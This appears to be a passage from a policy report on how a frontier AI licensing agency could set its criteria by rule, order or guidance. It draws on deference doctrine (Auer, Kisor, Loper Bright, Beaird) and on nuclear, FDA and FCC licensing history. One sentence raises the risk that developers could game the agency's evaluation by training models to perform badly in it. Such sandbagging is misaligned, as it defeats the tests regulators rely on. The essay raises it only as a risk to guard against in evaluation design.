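The order's main weakness is that it may surprise the developer. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer when the Labor Department announced in legal briefs that drug companies owed their sales representatives overtime. For decades the department had not objected to the companies' practice of not paying it, and they faced large bills for past work. A developer refused a license under a new reading of "public sources" would suffer less harm, since it could add safeguards and apply again. But if the agency had previously compared models with paid products, the developer could argue unfair surprise and also invoke the change-in-position doctrine. The agency could avoid most of this problem by publishing guidance before the training run.

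### Rules that only repeat the statute

The agency can't get deference for its reading of a rule that adds nothing to the statute. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Attorney General had declared that doctors who prescribed lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted-suicide law were not serving a "legitimate medical purpose". That phrase came from a Justice Department regulation, so the government asked for *Auer* deference. The Supreme Court refused because the regulation did little more than restate the federal drug statute, and an agency gains no special authority to interpret words it has copied from Congress.

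If the licensing statute requires "adequate safeguards" and the agency's rule requires "safeguards that are adequate", any later interpretation of the rule is really an interpretation of the statute. The sentence about public sources is safer because it requires developers to compare a model with what attackers can already get, which the words "adequate safeguards" do not.

### Loper Bright and power that Congress delegates

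An agency that loses *Auer* deference because its rule merely copies the statute has been in a weaker position since 2024. Before then, it could sometimes rely on *Chevron* (1984), which gave similar deference to an agency's reading of the statute itself, but *Loper Bright* removed that option.

The case began with a requirement that herring boats pay for the government observers they carried. The fisheries statute did not clearly authorize this requirement. Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on section 706 of the APA, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that an ambiguity in a statute does not by itself show that Congress wanted the agency to resolve it. In his view, a statute has a best reading, which judges must find even when the question is difficult.

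Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the decision to the agency. Roberts mentioned statutes that expressly tell an agency to define a term, and statutes that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In these cases, the court determines the limits of the agency's power and checks that the agency made a reasoned choice within them. This is consistent with the rest of the opinion, because the judge still decides the legal question of how much power Congress delegated, and the agency makes policy within those limits.

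A licensing statute could forbid licenses for models that give "material uplift" without defining the term. If the agency then said that help counts as uplift even when attackers could buy it elsewhere, a court would ask whether that is the best reading of the words, and the agency could lose even if its view was sensible. If Congress instead wrote "material uplift, as the agency defines it", the agency could choose whether to measure uplift against free sources or all sources, as long as it explained why. It still couldn't define uplift to include a model that gives attackers no help at all.

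*Rutherford v. United States* shows that a court will enforce such limits. Congress had told the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, to describe the "extraordinary and compelling" reasons that could justify reducing a prisoner's sentence. Among these reasons, the Commission included certain changes in sentencing law that Congress had not made retroactive. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright Surfaces in the Supreme Court’s Opinion in Rutherford*, the six justices from the *Loper Bright* majority held that these changes could not qualify, despite the Commission's policy statement.

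*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Auer*, but it made *Auer* harder to defend. The sentence of section 706 that the Court relied on in *Loper Bright* also tells courts to determine the meaning of an agency's action, and a rule is an agency action. Kagan argued in *Kisor* that this sentence doesn't specify how closely courts must look, but the Court rejected much the same argument for statutes five years later. Roberts wrote in *Kisor* that deference on rules and deference on statutes raise distinct issues, so he may still think that an agency's reading deserves more weight when the agency wrote the rule than when Congress wrote the law.

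### What Skidmore leaves

An agency that gets no deference can still try to persuade the court. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), meatpacking workers wanted overtime for nights they spent at the plant in case of fire. The official in charge of the overtime law had published his views on waiting time. The Supreme Court said those views didn't bind judges but deserved weight depending on their thoroughness, the quality of their reasoning, and their consistency with the agency's earlier and later statements. *Loper Bright* kept this approach for statutes, and *Kisor* kept it for cases where an agency's reading of its own rule doesn't meet the conditions for deference.

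Under *Skidmore*, the staff email interpreting "public sources" would carry almost no weight. A guidance document that reported how often attackers pay for AI tools, and that the agency had followed for three years, might persuade an undecided judge. So might an order in which the agency analyzed the same evidence. If the judge finds both readings reasonable but thinks the developer's is slightly better, the agency wins under *Auer* and loses under *Skidmore*.

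A good explanation therefore helps the agency under either approach, since what makes a reading persuasive also helps to show fair and considered judgment. But developers can't rely on a merely persuasive interpretation as they could on a precise rule, because one court may find it convincing and another may not.

### How lower courts have applied Kisor

Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted in *Kisor* that judges who used all their ordinary interpretive tools would almost always find a best reading and seldom need to defer. To test how courts behaved, Hammond and Walker collected decisions citing *Kisor* or its predecessors from the day *Kisor* was decided until June 27, 2024, the day before *Loper Bright*. Of 991 decisions citing *Kisor*, 466 reviewed an agency's interpretation of a regulation, including 182 from federal appeals courts and 224 from federal district courts.

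Agencies won 57.5% of those 466 cases. Courts considered whether the rule was ambiguous in 88.4% of cases, but they discussed each of the last three conditions (official position, expertise, and fair and considered judgment) in only about one in five. When they considered ambiguity, they found the rule unambiguous 65.8% of the time. Agencies won 51.7% of the cases in which the court found the rule unambiguous, compared with 84.4% of those in which it found the rule ambiguous.

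These figures are discouraging for an agency that plans to write a vague rule and interpret it later. In about two-thirds of the cases that reached the question, the court found a single meaning, and the agency had chosen that meaning only about half the time. A deliberately loose criterion might do better, because judges would find it ambiguous more often. But they could also settle its meaning using the agency's published explanation, which the agency would have written before it knew which reading it wanted.

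Courts also applied *Kisor* inconsistently. Those that deferred worked through all five conditions only 42.1% of the time. One appeals court described *Kisor* as reaffirming and clarifying *Auer*, while another wrote a week later that *Kisor* had "all but overruled" *Auer*. Results also varied by agency: the Labor Department won 35.6% of its 59 cases, and the Social Security Administration won all 13 of its cases.

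Earlier studies found that agencies won roughly 71% to 82% of cases under the older version of the doctrine, but Hammond and Walker warn against attributing the gap to *Kisor*. The studies chose and classified cases differently, and agencies may have changed which interpretations they chose to defend. Their conclusion that the five conditions are unworkable calls for the same caution, because they had no comparable measure of how consistently courts applied the older version.

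### Beaird v. United States

The Supreme Court is now reconsidering a doctrine closely related to *Auer* deference. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a person who illegally possesses a gun can face a longer sentence if the gun can take a "large capacity magazine". The guideline doesn't give a number, but the Sentencing Commission's official commentary defines the term as a magazine that holds more than 15 rounds. Kendrick Beaird's magazine held 17. He argues that this is an ordinary size today and that judges should not have to accept the Commission's figure. A frontier AI agency would face the same dispute if it adopted "material uplift" in a rule and put the 20-point line in a commentary.

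In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Court told judges to treat the Sentencing Guidelines commentary like an agency's reading of its own rule, and quoted the strong language of *Seminole Rock*. Appeals courts have disagreed since 2019 about whether *Kisor*'s limits apply to the commentary (Baker Donelson, *Supreme Court to Reconsider Deference to Sentencing Guidelines Commentary*). The Fifth Circuit, which upheld Beaird's six-year sentence, lets the commentary control even when the guideline is unambiguous. The justices agreed to decide whether *Stinson* still states the right rule.

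The federal government doesn't defend the Fifth Circuit's approach. In its *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur*, the Department of Justice argues that *Stinson* adopted the *Seminole Rock* doctrine with all its limits, including those that *Kisor* later spelled out. It notes that the Court in *Seminole Rock* first found that the price regulation clearly covered the case, and turned to the agency's view only to remove any doubt. The government wants the Fifth Circuit to look for ambiguity first, but it expects that courts will still often follow the commentary. At least four of the Commission's seven voting members must approve commentary at a public meeting, and the Commission put the 15-round definition out for public comment in 2006, together with the guideline it explains.

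Few guidance documents have that history. The licensing agency could replicate it by publishing an official commentary with each proposed rule and having the commissioners vote on both. Courts would then be more likely to defer to the commentary, but the agency would already have done most of the work needed to put the 20-point line in the rule itself. The main benefit would be that the agency could change the number more easily later.

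The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting neither side and asked the justices to overrule *Auer* if they reach that question. Since neither Beaird nor the government defended *Stinson* as the Fifth Circuit reads it, the Court appointed a lawyer, Anthony Dick, to do so.

At the argument on October 13, 2026, Gorsuch was the most hostile to deference. He worried that a ruling for the Commission would leave "a pretty big hole" in *Loper Bright* because other agencies would claim the same power to issue binding interpretations. Most of his colleagues seemed unconvinced, according to *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), a critical account from the liberal commentary site Balls & Strikes. Roberts replied that *Loper Bright* concerned executive agencies interpreting statutes, while the Commission belongs to the judicial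 branch and gives advice that judges needn't follow. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson suggested that Gorsuch's real disagreement was with the system Congress had created.

Justice Samuel Alito asked how judges could define a large magazine without the commentary. When Beaird's lawyer proposed comparing it with the average gun, Alito doubted that this could work without "some degree of deference" to the Commission's policy choice, though he was one of the four justices who refused to endorse *Auer* in 2019. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* also raises the practical concern that a ruling against deference might lead thousands of prisoners to ask for new sentences.

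The Supreme Court's docket showed no decision in *Beaird v. United States* as of December 2, 2026. Baker Donelson expects one by June 2027.

### How the outcome could affect the choice of procedure

If the justices adopt the government's position, a frontier AI agency would be under the same law as now. It could expect courts to defer to its official, well-explained reading of an ambiguous rule, so guidance and orders would be useful for settling details such as which products the comparison teams may use. Leaving the main threshold to interpretation would still be a large risk.

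The Court might instead preserve the stronger version of *Stinson* only for the Sentencing Commission. Roberts's reasons would not help a licensing agency, which is part of the executive branch and issues binding decisions. The agency would benefit only if later courts accepted the argument that Gorsuch fears, and even then it would probably need similar language in its own statute.

A ruling that ends deference to the commentary but doesn't mention *Auer* would also leave the agency's formal position unchanged. But lower courts might treat it as another hint to interpret rules themselves. The agency would have more reason to settle important terms in the text of a rule.

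Overruling *Auer* would change the most. The Court seems unlikely to do so in this case, given the narrow question and the tone of the argument, but it may have the votes in a later one. Two of the five justices who voted to keep *Auer* in 2019, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, have left the Court, and Ginsburg's successor, Amy Coney Barrett, joined the majority in *Loper Bright*.

A vague rule could then be worse for the agency than no rule, because the agency would have to follow the words "public sources" and judges would decide what they meant. If Congress had expressly told the agency to define material uplift and hadn't required a rule, the agency could do better by developing the definition in license orders, where courts would review its choices as delegated policy. Or it could write the precise test into a rule and defend it once. Guidance would lose the most legal value,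 because the agency's reading of its rule would have only *Skidmore* weight, however official the document was.

Even if *Auer* were overruled, agencies would keep some discretion under loosely worded rules. Kavanaugh noted in *Kisor* that an agency applying terms such as "reasonable" or "feasible" is using discretion that the rule gives it. He called judicial review of those choices "more *State Farm* than *Auer*", meaning that a court checks whether the agency explained itself. In the uplift rule, "substantially" is arguably such a term, but "public sources" is not. An agency that expects *Auer* to be overruled could therefore define "public sources" in the rule and state there that it will judge from the evidence about each model whether the increase is substantial.

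## How nuclear, drug and broadcast licensing agencies set their criteria

Courts can rule only on whether an agency adopted a licensing criterion lawfully, so the best evidence on whether a criterion will work comes from agencies that have issued licenses for decades. Nuclear regulators judged reactors one at a time before they wrote general rules. The FDA set by rule what counts as proof that a drug works, but still judges each drug individually. The FCC chose between rival broadcasters under a policy statement whose central assumption it didn't test for 28 years.

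In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) scored federal agencies on features that an AI regulator might need, such as expert staff and the use of risk assessments. The nuclear, drug and broadcast agencies all scored in the top 5%. But the scores are based partly on counts of words in each agency's regulations, and the researchers warn against reading them as endorsements. They found no FCC regulation that seemed relevant to AI, so the FCC is useful here only for how it set its criteria.

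### Judging reactors one at a time

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a utility needed a construction permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a reactor and an operating license to run it. The AEC asked permit applicants for "reasonable assurance" that they could operate the plant "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". It had no universal technical standards for judging this. The official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, says this was because engineers did not yet know enough to write such standards and because the AEC wanted companies to try different designs.

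Individual review was manageable because there were few reactors, with only 14 operating or under construction in 1962. AEC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, examined each proposal. The committee's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

That judgment came under pressure the same year, when a group of utilities called the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was far more complex than the others. The expert panel reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC also refused to give Michigan's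 governor a copy of the panel's report.

In August 1956 the AEC's commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional" to it. One of the majority said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program". Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the panel's reports on license applications and to hold a public hearing on each reactor.

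The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. It reasoned that the AEC could wait until the operating license stage to make its definitive safety finding, and that the company was building at its own risk. The reactor, Fermi 1, started up in 1963. Part of its fuel melted in 1966, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

A frontier AI agency could end up in the AEC's position if it licensed training and release separately. It might allow a training run while it still had doubts, and then have to refuse release to a developer that had already spent $500 million. The developer would have known the risk, but officials who wanted American AI to advance quickly would find it hard to say no.

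### The general design criteria of 1971

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began drafting general criteria as utilities ordered more reactors in the mid-1960s. It published 27 draft criteria in 1965 and proposed a revised list of 70 in July 1967. Reviewers used both drafts, though neither had legal force. At one plant with three reactors, they evaluated the first two against the 27 criteria and the third against the 70. The AEC adopted a final set of 55 in February 1971.

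These criteria are binding, but many are loosely worded. Criterion 35 requires "abundant" emergency cooling of the reactor core, enough to limit a dangerous reaction between water and the fuel's metal casing to "negligible amounts". Each applicant proposes its own more detailed design criteria, and reviewers decide whether they satisfy the general ones. The AEC thus continued to judge designs plant by plant after the 1971 rule, though every applicant now had to solve the same problems.

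### Emergency core cooling

Requiring "abundant" emergency cooling did not settle the most contentious safety question of the time, which was whether that cooling would work. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel can still melt after the nuclear chain reaction stops, so emergency systems have to flood the core. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped without cooling the simulated core. In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission issued interim criteria, effective immediately, that limited the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, to 2,300°F. Opponents of new plants then attacked those criteria in one licensing hearing after another.

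In January 1972 the AEC moved the dispute into a single rulemaking, which went well beyond notice and comment by letting participants cross-examine witnesses. The hearing took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Some of the AEC's own researchers testified that they doubted the agency's calculations. In December 1973 the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200°F and told utilities which cautious assumptions to use when calculating the temperature. After that, an opponent could still argue that a particular plant would exceed the limit, but generally not that the limit was too high.

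Regulators added more detail in documents that don't bind applicants. The AEC started publishing what are now called regulatory guides in 1970, to describe methods its staff would accept. In 1975 the NRC issued a Standard Review Plan, which tells its reviewers what to check. Applicants may use other methods, but since 1982 a rule has required applicants for new plants to identify where they depart from the plan and explain why their approach is adequate. The result is a set of layers:

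| Layer | What it settles about core cooling | Binding on applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| General design criterion (1971) | Cooling must be "abundant" | Yes |
| Core cooling rule (1973) | Cladding may not exceed 2,200°F, and no more than 17% of its thickness may oxidize | Yes |
| Regulatory guides and review plan | Which methods staff will accept and what they will check | No |
| Individual license | Whether this plant's calculations are sound | Yes, for that plant |

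In 1988, after many more experiments, the NRC let utilities replace the cautious assumptions in their calculations with realistic models if they accounted for the uncertainty. It kept the temperature limit of 2,200°F.

### Changing requirements and construction costs

The two-step process let utilities start building before regulators had settled every safety question, and regulators could then order changes. Critics of the NRC blame those changes for much of the steep rise in American reactor costs in the 1970s and 1980s. If regulators add a requirement after workers have poured concrete, the workers may have to tear it out while the utility pays interest on its loans. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led to many new requirements for plants still under construction.

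It is much harder to estimate how much of the increase these changes caused. Interest rates were high in the same years, plants were getting larger, and utilities slowed construction because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. It also finds that the cost of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation explains only part of that increase.

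Those findings make it unlikely that regulation was the only cause. But they don't rule out a large effect, because a changed requirement also creates soft costs when engineers redraw plans and supervisors wait for them. The evidence supports the claim that late changes raised costs, but it doesn't establish precisely what share of the increase they caused.

The NRC imposed some of the costly changes by rule, including a 1980 fire-safety rule that required alterations at plants already in operation, so the nuclear case does not show that rules are cheaper for applicants than orders. Utilities were hurt because they learned of requirements late, which can happen under either procedure. Since the 1980s the NRC has generally had to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would make it substantially safer and be worth the cost, unless the change is needed to protect the public adequately.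 Developer D, which deleted its early model copies before the agency asked for them, would benefit from a similar limit.

### Certifying a whole design by rule

In 1989 the NRC offered utilities a single license covering both construction and operation. It also let manufacturers get reactor designs certified through rulemaking. A utility that chooses a certified design doesn't have to defend the design in its own licensing review, which concentrates on the site and the utility.

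The NRC certified four designs this way between 1997 and 2006. Utilities have built only one of them in the United States, the AP1000, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took almost four years after the application to certify the AP1000, and Vogtle's builders later needed dozens of license amendments because they had to depart from approved details.

If an AI agency took four years to certify a model by rule so that many companies could build licensed products on it, most developers would have replaced the model long before the agency finished. The same wait is tolerable for a reactor that will run for 60 years.

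### Part 53 and new kinds of reactor

Regulators wrote the 1971 criteria for reactors cooled by ordinary water, the type nearly all American utilities were building. Only slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to other types, and regulators would have to change or replace the rest. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that both the two-step licensing route (Part 50 of the NRC's regulations) and the newer one-step route (Part 52) fit many current designs poorly because they also assume water-cooled reactors.

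In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework for any reactor technology. The NRC approved the resulting rule, Part 53, on March 25, 2026, and it took effect on April 29. The approval came more than a year before Congress's deadline at the end of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), but seven years after the statute.

Part 53 relies more on analyzing the proposed plant's risks and less on prescribing equipment than the older licensing routes, which developers can still use. The NRC expects the rule to make licensing faster and cheaper, but it is too new to tell whether it will. It may also change soon, since the NRC issued it during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations that President Trump had ordered (K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)).

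### The FDA's definition of a good study

Until 1962 a company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. Congress then also required "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, which it defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. This requirement also covered drugs the FDA had already cleared. About 4,000 of those were still on sale, along with thousands of copies that manufacturers had never submitted for review.

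Expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences examined roughly 16,500 of companies' claims for 4,000 drugs. They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and that only 434 drugs were effective for every use their makers claimed. The FDA had to offer each company a hearing before withdrawing a drug, and a single application filled about 30 volumes.

In September 1969, the FDA issued a regulation defining an adequate and well-controlled study. A court blocked it because the agency had not given the notice the APA requires. The FDA reissued the regulation in May 1970, and it survived a challenge in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970).

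A study had to state its objectives, limit bias in choosing and assigning subjects, explain its measurements, and compare the results with a control. The FDA recognized four kinds of control: no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment, and records of earlier patients. Uncontrolled studies could support a claim but not prove it, and isolated case reports did not count. A company without a study that met the definition would not get a hearing.

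The Supreme Court upheld this approach in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), relying on *Storer*, its decision about the FCC's station limit. Justice William Douglas wrote that manufacturers had "full and precise notice of the evidence they must present". The FDA could not have reviewed thousands of drugs if it had to hold a hearing for every company, even those with nothing to present.

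Hynson itself won a hearing, however. The company made Lutrexin, a drug for premature labor. It first sent the expert panel a list of published references, an unpublished study and a testimonial letter, and it added more data later. Most of the justices thought its evidence was good enough to earn a hearing. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Hynson should get one but would have left open whether the FDA's rule was valid.

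### What the drug rule left open

Under a footnote in *Hynson*, the FDA can refuse a hearing only when a study fails a precise part of the rule. A reviewer can easily see whether a study contains a summary of its statistical methods. But the rule also required "adequate assurance" that the subjects were "suitable", which is a matter of judgment. Douglas wrote that it might be improper to refuse a hearing on that ground. The same distinction would apply to an AI rule that required a "realistic" simulated network and at least 50 teams. The agency could reject an application with 30 teams without a hearing, but might have to hold one if a developer disputed whether a network was realistic.

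Even the precise parts of the rule took work to apply. When the FDA withdrew a drug called Protamide without a hearing in 1972, it explained item by item why none of the manufacturer's evidence qualified. The rule also let a company ask for a waiver of requirements that did not reasonably fit its study.

Even with a definition of a good study, the FDA still has to decide whether to approve each drug by judging whether its benefits outweigh its side effects and for which patients.

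Orders could also settle a question for many companies at once. By 1969 there were an estimated five identical or similar products for every drug with an application in effect. The Supreme Court let the FDA rule on a drug and all its copies in a single proceeding, as long as every manufacturer had a chance to take part. With separate proceedings, one company could lose its product months before its competitors lost theirs.

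The current version of the rule keeps the same basic structure and adds a fifth kind of control, a comparison of different doses. The rule has probably lasted because the FDA wrote down methods that medical researchers had already developed and broadly accepted. Nobody in *Hynson* seriously disputed that these were sound scientific principles.

### How the FCC chose between broadcasters

The FCC had a different problem, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. When several qualified applicants wanted one license, it held a comparative hearing to choose the best. KPMG's *History of the Broadcast License Application Process* (2000), a study for the FCC, lists the factors in the agency's 1965 policy statement on these hearings. They included the applicant's other media holdings, proposed programs, and past broadcasting record, and whether the station's owners would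 manage it full time.

The FCC called that last factor "integration" of ownership and management. It had begun as a mild preference in a 1947 decision, for use when other significant factors were equal. The FCC reasoned that owners who worked at a station would care more about it and hear more from the community. It eventually turned the preference into a formula, adding up a score for each owner who planned to work there:

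> Score = 10,000 × share of ownership × (weekly hours ÷ 40)<sup>2</sup>

A sole owner who promised to work 40 hours a week scored 10,000 points, and one who promised 36 hours scored 8,100. A lead of 1,250 points outweighed local residence and broadcasting experience. The FCC would therefore prefer a newcomer to both radio and the town who offered 40 hours over a lifelong resident and veteran broadcaster who offered 36.

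### Bechtel and the untested preference

Susan Bechtel was one of four applicants for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware. Her station would have reached 21% more people than the winner's, but she didn't plan to manage it herself. When she challenged the FCC's "integration preference" for owners who manage their own stations, the agency replied that she should raise the matter in a rulemaking. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1992 because the preference came from a policy statement, which did not excuse the FCC from answering her challenge.

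In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), Judge Stephen Williams held that the FCC's preference for applicants who promised to run their own stations was arbitrary and capricious. In 28 years, the FCC had gathered no evidence that owner-run stations served the public better, and it didn't know how long license winners kept their promises. Winners could sell a station after a year to a buyer who had no intention of managing it.

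The FCC asked the court to defer to its predictions. Williams answered that an agency with wide freedom to act on predictions has a duty to check whether they come true. He also thought the formula only looked objective, since the FCC had no data to justify squaring the hours rather than cubing them. Officials still had to decide which jobs counted as management and which promises to believe.

Meanwhile, applicants had learned how to get high scores. One firm got full credit for a managing partner who held 10% of the equity and had paid $10 for it. The FCC also gave credit for minority and female owners, and KPMG's *Logistic Regression Models of the Broadcast License Award Process* (2000) found signs that some of this participation was a sham. Minority participation was greatest where minority members held little of the equity. This pattern comes from a sample of about 60 hearings and doesn't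 prove what any particular applicant intended.

### After Bechtel

The D.C. Circuit soon threw out other permits that rested on the preference, as in *Mazo Radio Co. v. FCC*. The FCC froze its comparative cases in February 1994. In 1997 Congress required auctions for most new commercial licenses and let the FCC decide how to handle older applications.

The FCC chose auctions for those too. In *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998), it counted about 150 unresolved proceedings involving more than 600 applications. Even before the freeze, a routine hearing case took three to five years or more. Because the FCC had treated experience and local residence as additions to the integration score, it could not predict which of its other criteria the courts would uphold.

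The FCC could have left the preference untested for just as long if it had adopted it by notice and comment in 1965, and Bechtel would have had more trouble challenging a rule than a policy statement. Neither rulemaking nor case-by-case adjudication makes an agency collect evidence after it has set a criterion, so the agency or Congress has to plan for that separately.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

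Frontier AI most resembles 1950s nuclear power in its number of applicants. KPMG counted 1,064 applications in the FCC's comparative hearings from 1978 to 1981 alone, whereas an AI agency might decide ten a year. It could examine each model closely and would have less need for the FDA's power to refuse hearings. It also wouldn't have to rank applicants as the FCC did, because licensing one model doesn't use up a frequency that another needs.

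The FCC's trouble with applicants gaming its criteria is more relevant. Williams warned that once an agency publishes the features that predict success, applicants will imitate them and the features will predict it less well. AI developers could likewise game the standard exercise by training models to do badly in it.

AI differs most from reactors and drugs in its pace of technological change. The AEC's criteria remained usable for decades because utilities kept building the same general type of reactor. Congress did not order a framework for other types until 48 years after the AEC adopted its criteria. An AI agency can't expect its criteria to last that long. The FDA's approach is more promising, because a rule about how to run a fair test can outlast the products it was written for. But the FDA could draw on an established science of clinical trials, and AI evaluation is much less settled.

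Carpenter (2024), a political scientist, asks whether "approval regulation" would suit frontier AI. In such a system, like the FDA's, a company must run at least a minimum set of experiments, and the government bases its licensing decision on them. Carpenter sees several reasons why a simple version would fit badly. The product is hard to define, since a model can be adapted and combined with other software. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the possible harms. The risks may also spread, and several companies may share responsibility for building and using one system. He thinks better testing methods could overcome some of these difficulties.

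The NRC could improve the calculations behind its core cooling rule and keep the 2,200°F limit, because a temperature means the same thing whichever model an engineer uses to predict it. A gap of 20 percentage points, however, has meaning only for the exercise that produced it. If the agency makes the simulated network harder to break into, the same AI model might produce a gap of 12 points, and the agency would have to justify a new threshold.

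*Certified Safe* (2024), a later report that cites Carpenter's work, is more favorable to licensing. It argues for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation but, like Carpenter, makes approval depend on work that still has to be done, recommending several preparations for governments before they apply it to frontier models. The report also notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those approvals are limited evidence about frontier models, because the FDA judges a device for a stated medical use and a frontier model has no such list of uses.

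An AI agency could avoid the FCC's mistake by testing its exercise against a more realistic one. The same teams would attack an isolated copy of a real utility's network, with and without the model, and the agency would check whether the model helped them about as much as it had in the original exercise. If the agency waited for real attacks instead, it would learn little from models it had refused to license, and ten licenses a year would provide few cases to study.

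## Dividing the criteria among rules, decisions and guidance

A frontier AI agency can set different criteria in different ways. Nuclear regulators took decades to arrive at a mix of binding rules, staff guides and individual licenses for settling how well a reactor's emergency cooling had to work. A new agency could plan its own mix from the start by applying four tests to each criterion.

### Four tests for placing a criterion

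The agency should first ask how fast the science or other basis for a criterion is changing, which may be much slower than the pace of AI. A rule that takes ten months of formal waiting to amend is a poor place for a number that will probably look wrong in a year. By contrast, a duty to report stolen model weights within three days would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's.

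The second test is how many developers the criterion affects. Writing a rule takes about the same amount of work whether it covers five developers or five hundred, while the work of making individual decisions grows with each application. With perhaps ten applications a year, the agency can leave a lot to individual judgment. But some criteria also govern people who never apply. A university lab that wants to know whether it needs a license won't be a party to any license decision, and may learn little from someone else's.

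The third question is how much learning of a criterion late would harm a developer, which depends largely on whether it can still fix the problem. Applicant A could add identity checks to its model in a few weeks. Developer D, which had deleted its early copies, would have to spend another $500 million on training. Developers need to know about requirements like D's before they start training.

The last factor is how reliably the agency can measure compliance. The agency can put a criterion in a rule and reject applications that fail it if any two competent reviewers would reach the same answer. Where reviewers would often disagree, even a precise rule would lead to disputes over how the test was run.

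These tests can conflict when the science is changing fast, which is a reason to wait, but a late requirement would be an expensive surprise for developers, which is a reason to announce it early. The agency can often reduce this conflict by making an early rule that doesn't commit it to a particular test. For example, a rule requiring every developer to keep copies of its model from several stages of training would have saved D, and the agency could issue it long before knowing how it will use the copies.

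### Five criteria

| Criterion | Pace of the science | Who is affected | Cost of a surprise | Measurability | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for needing a license | Fast, since better algorithms do more with less computing power | All developers, including those that never apply | High, since a training run could turn out to be illegal | Good for computing power, poor for capability | Rule, plus orders covering individual models below the line |
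| Security of model weights | Moderate, since attackers improve but basic controls last | Every licensee | High, since data centers are expensive to rebuild | Good for specific controls, poor for overall resistance to a foreign state | Rule for basic controls, guidance on methods, orders for the overall judgment |
| Required evaluations | Fast | Every applicant | High if a test needs records from training | Fair, since reviewers can check how a developer ran a test | Rule for the duty and the records, guidance for the current tests |
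| Acceptable result on "material uplift" | Very fast | A few applicants a year | Moderate, since developers can usually add safeguards | Poor so far | Orders first, then guidance, then perhaps a rule |
| Incident reporting | Slow | Every licensee | High, since nobody can meet a deadline that has passed | Good for the deadline, fair for what counts as an incident | Rule from the start, with examples in guidance |

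The threshold belongs in a rule because so many people have to know which side of it they are on. It will become outdated, so the agency needs a way to change it. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Under Secretary of Commerce could raise that number by rule, but developers would be protected from surprises because the change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations.

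However, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold. Suppose better algorithms let a developer use 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to build a model as capable as one that needed 10<sup>26</sup> when Congress passed the bill. The Under Secretary would have to consider such advances when reviewing the threshold, but only Congress could bring the new model under the law. A licensing statute should let the agency raise or lower the threshold, and also designate an individual dangerous model below it by reasoned order, much as the European Commission can.

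Weight security also needs early rules, because a thief who copies the weights can keep them forever. Smith suggests secure facilities and hardware, limits on who can reach the model, and programs to catch disloyal employees. An auditor can verify many controls of this kind, such as a requirement that two people approve any copying of the weights. It is much harder to tell whether all the controls together would stop a foreign intelligence service, and the agency would have to judge that for each developer. It would use guidance to describe the methods its staff currently trust.

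For evaluations, the agency could model its rule on the FDA's rule on clinical studies, which sets out what makes a study fair without prescribing a particular study. The agency's rule could require a comparison group, a minimum number of teams, saved copies of the model and disclosure of every run, including those that went badly for the developer. Guidance would name the simulated network and software, so the agency could replace an outdated network in weeks.

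Of all the criteria, the acceptable result on material uplift most needs to be decided case by case, because an early rule could miss a danger like the one in Applicant C's model. After several orders, the agency could summarize them in guidance so that the next developer doesn't have to piece the standard together. It should consider a rule once repeated runs of the exercise on the same model give similar results. With groups of 50 teams, similar results aren't guaranteed.

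Congress could settle one part of that criterion itself: whether help counts as uplift when a rival AI product offers the same help. The FRONTIER Act comes close to settling this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival's model doesn't count as a public source. But another part of the definition covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available" and doesn't mention foundation models, so a developer could argue that anything its competitor sells to the public is publicly available. A licensing statute should answer the question in one place.

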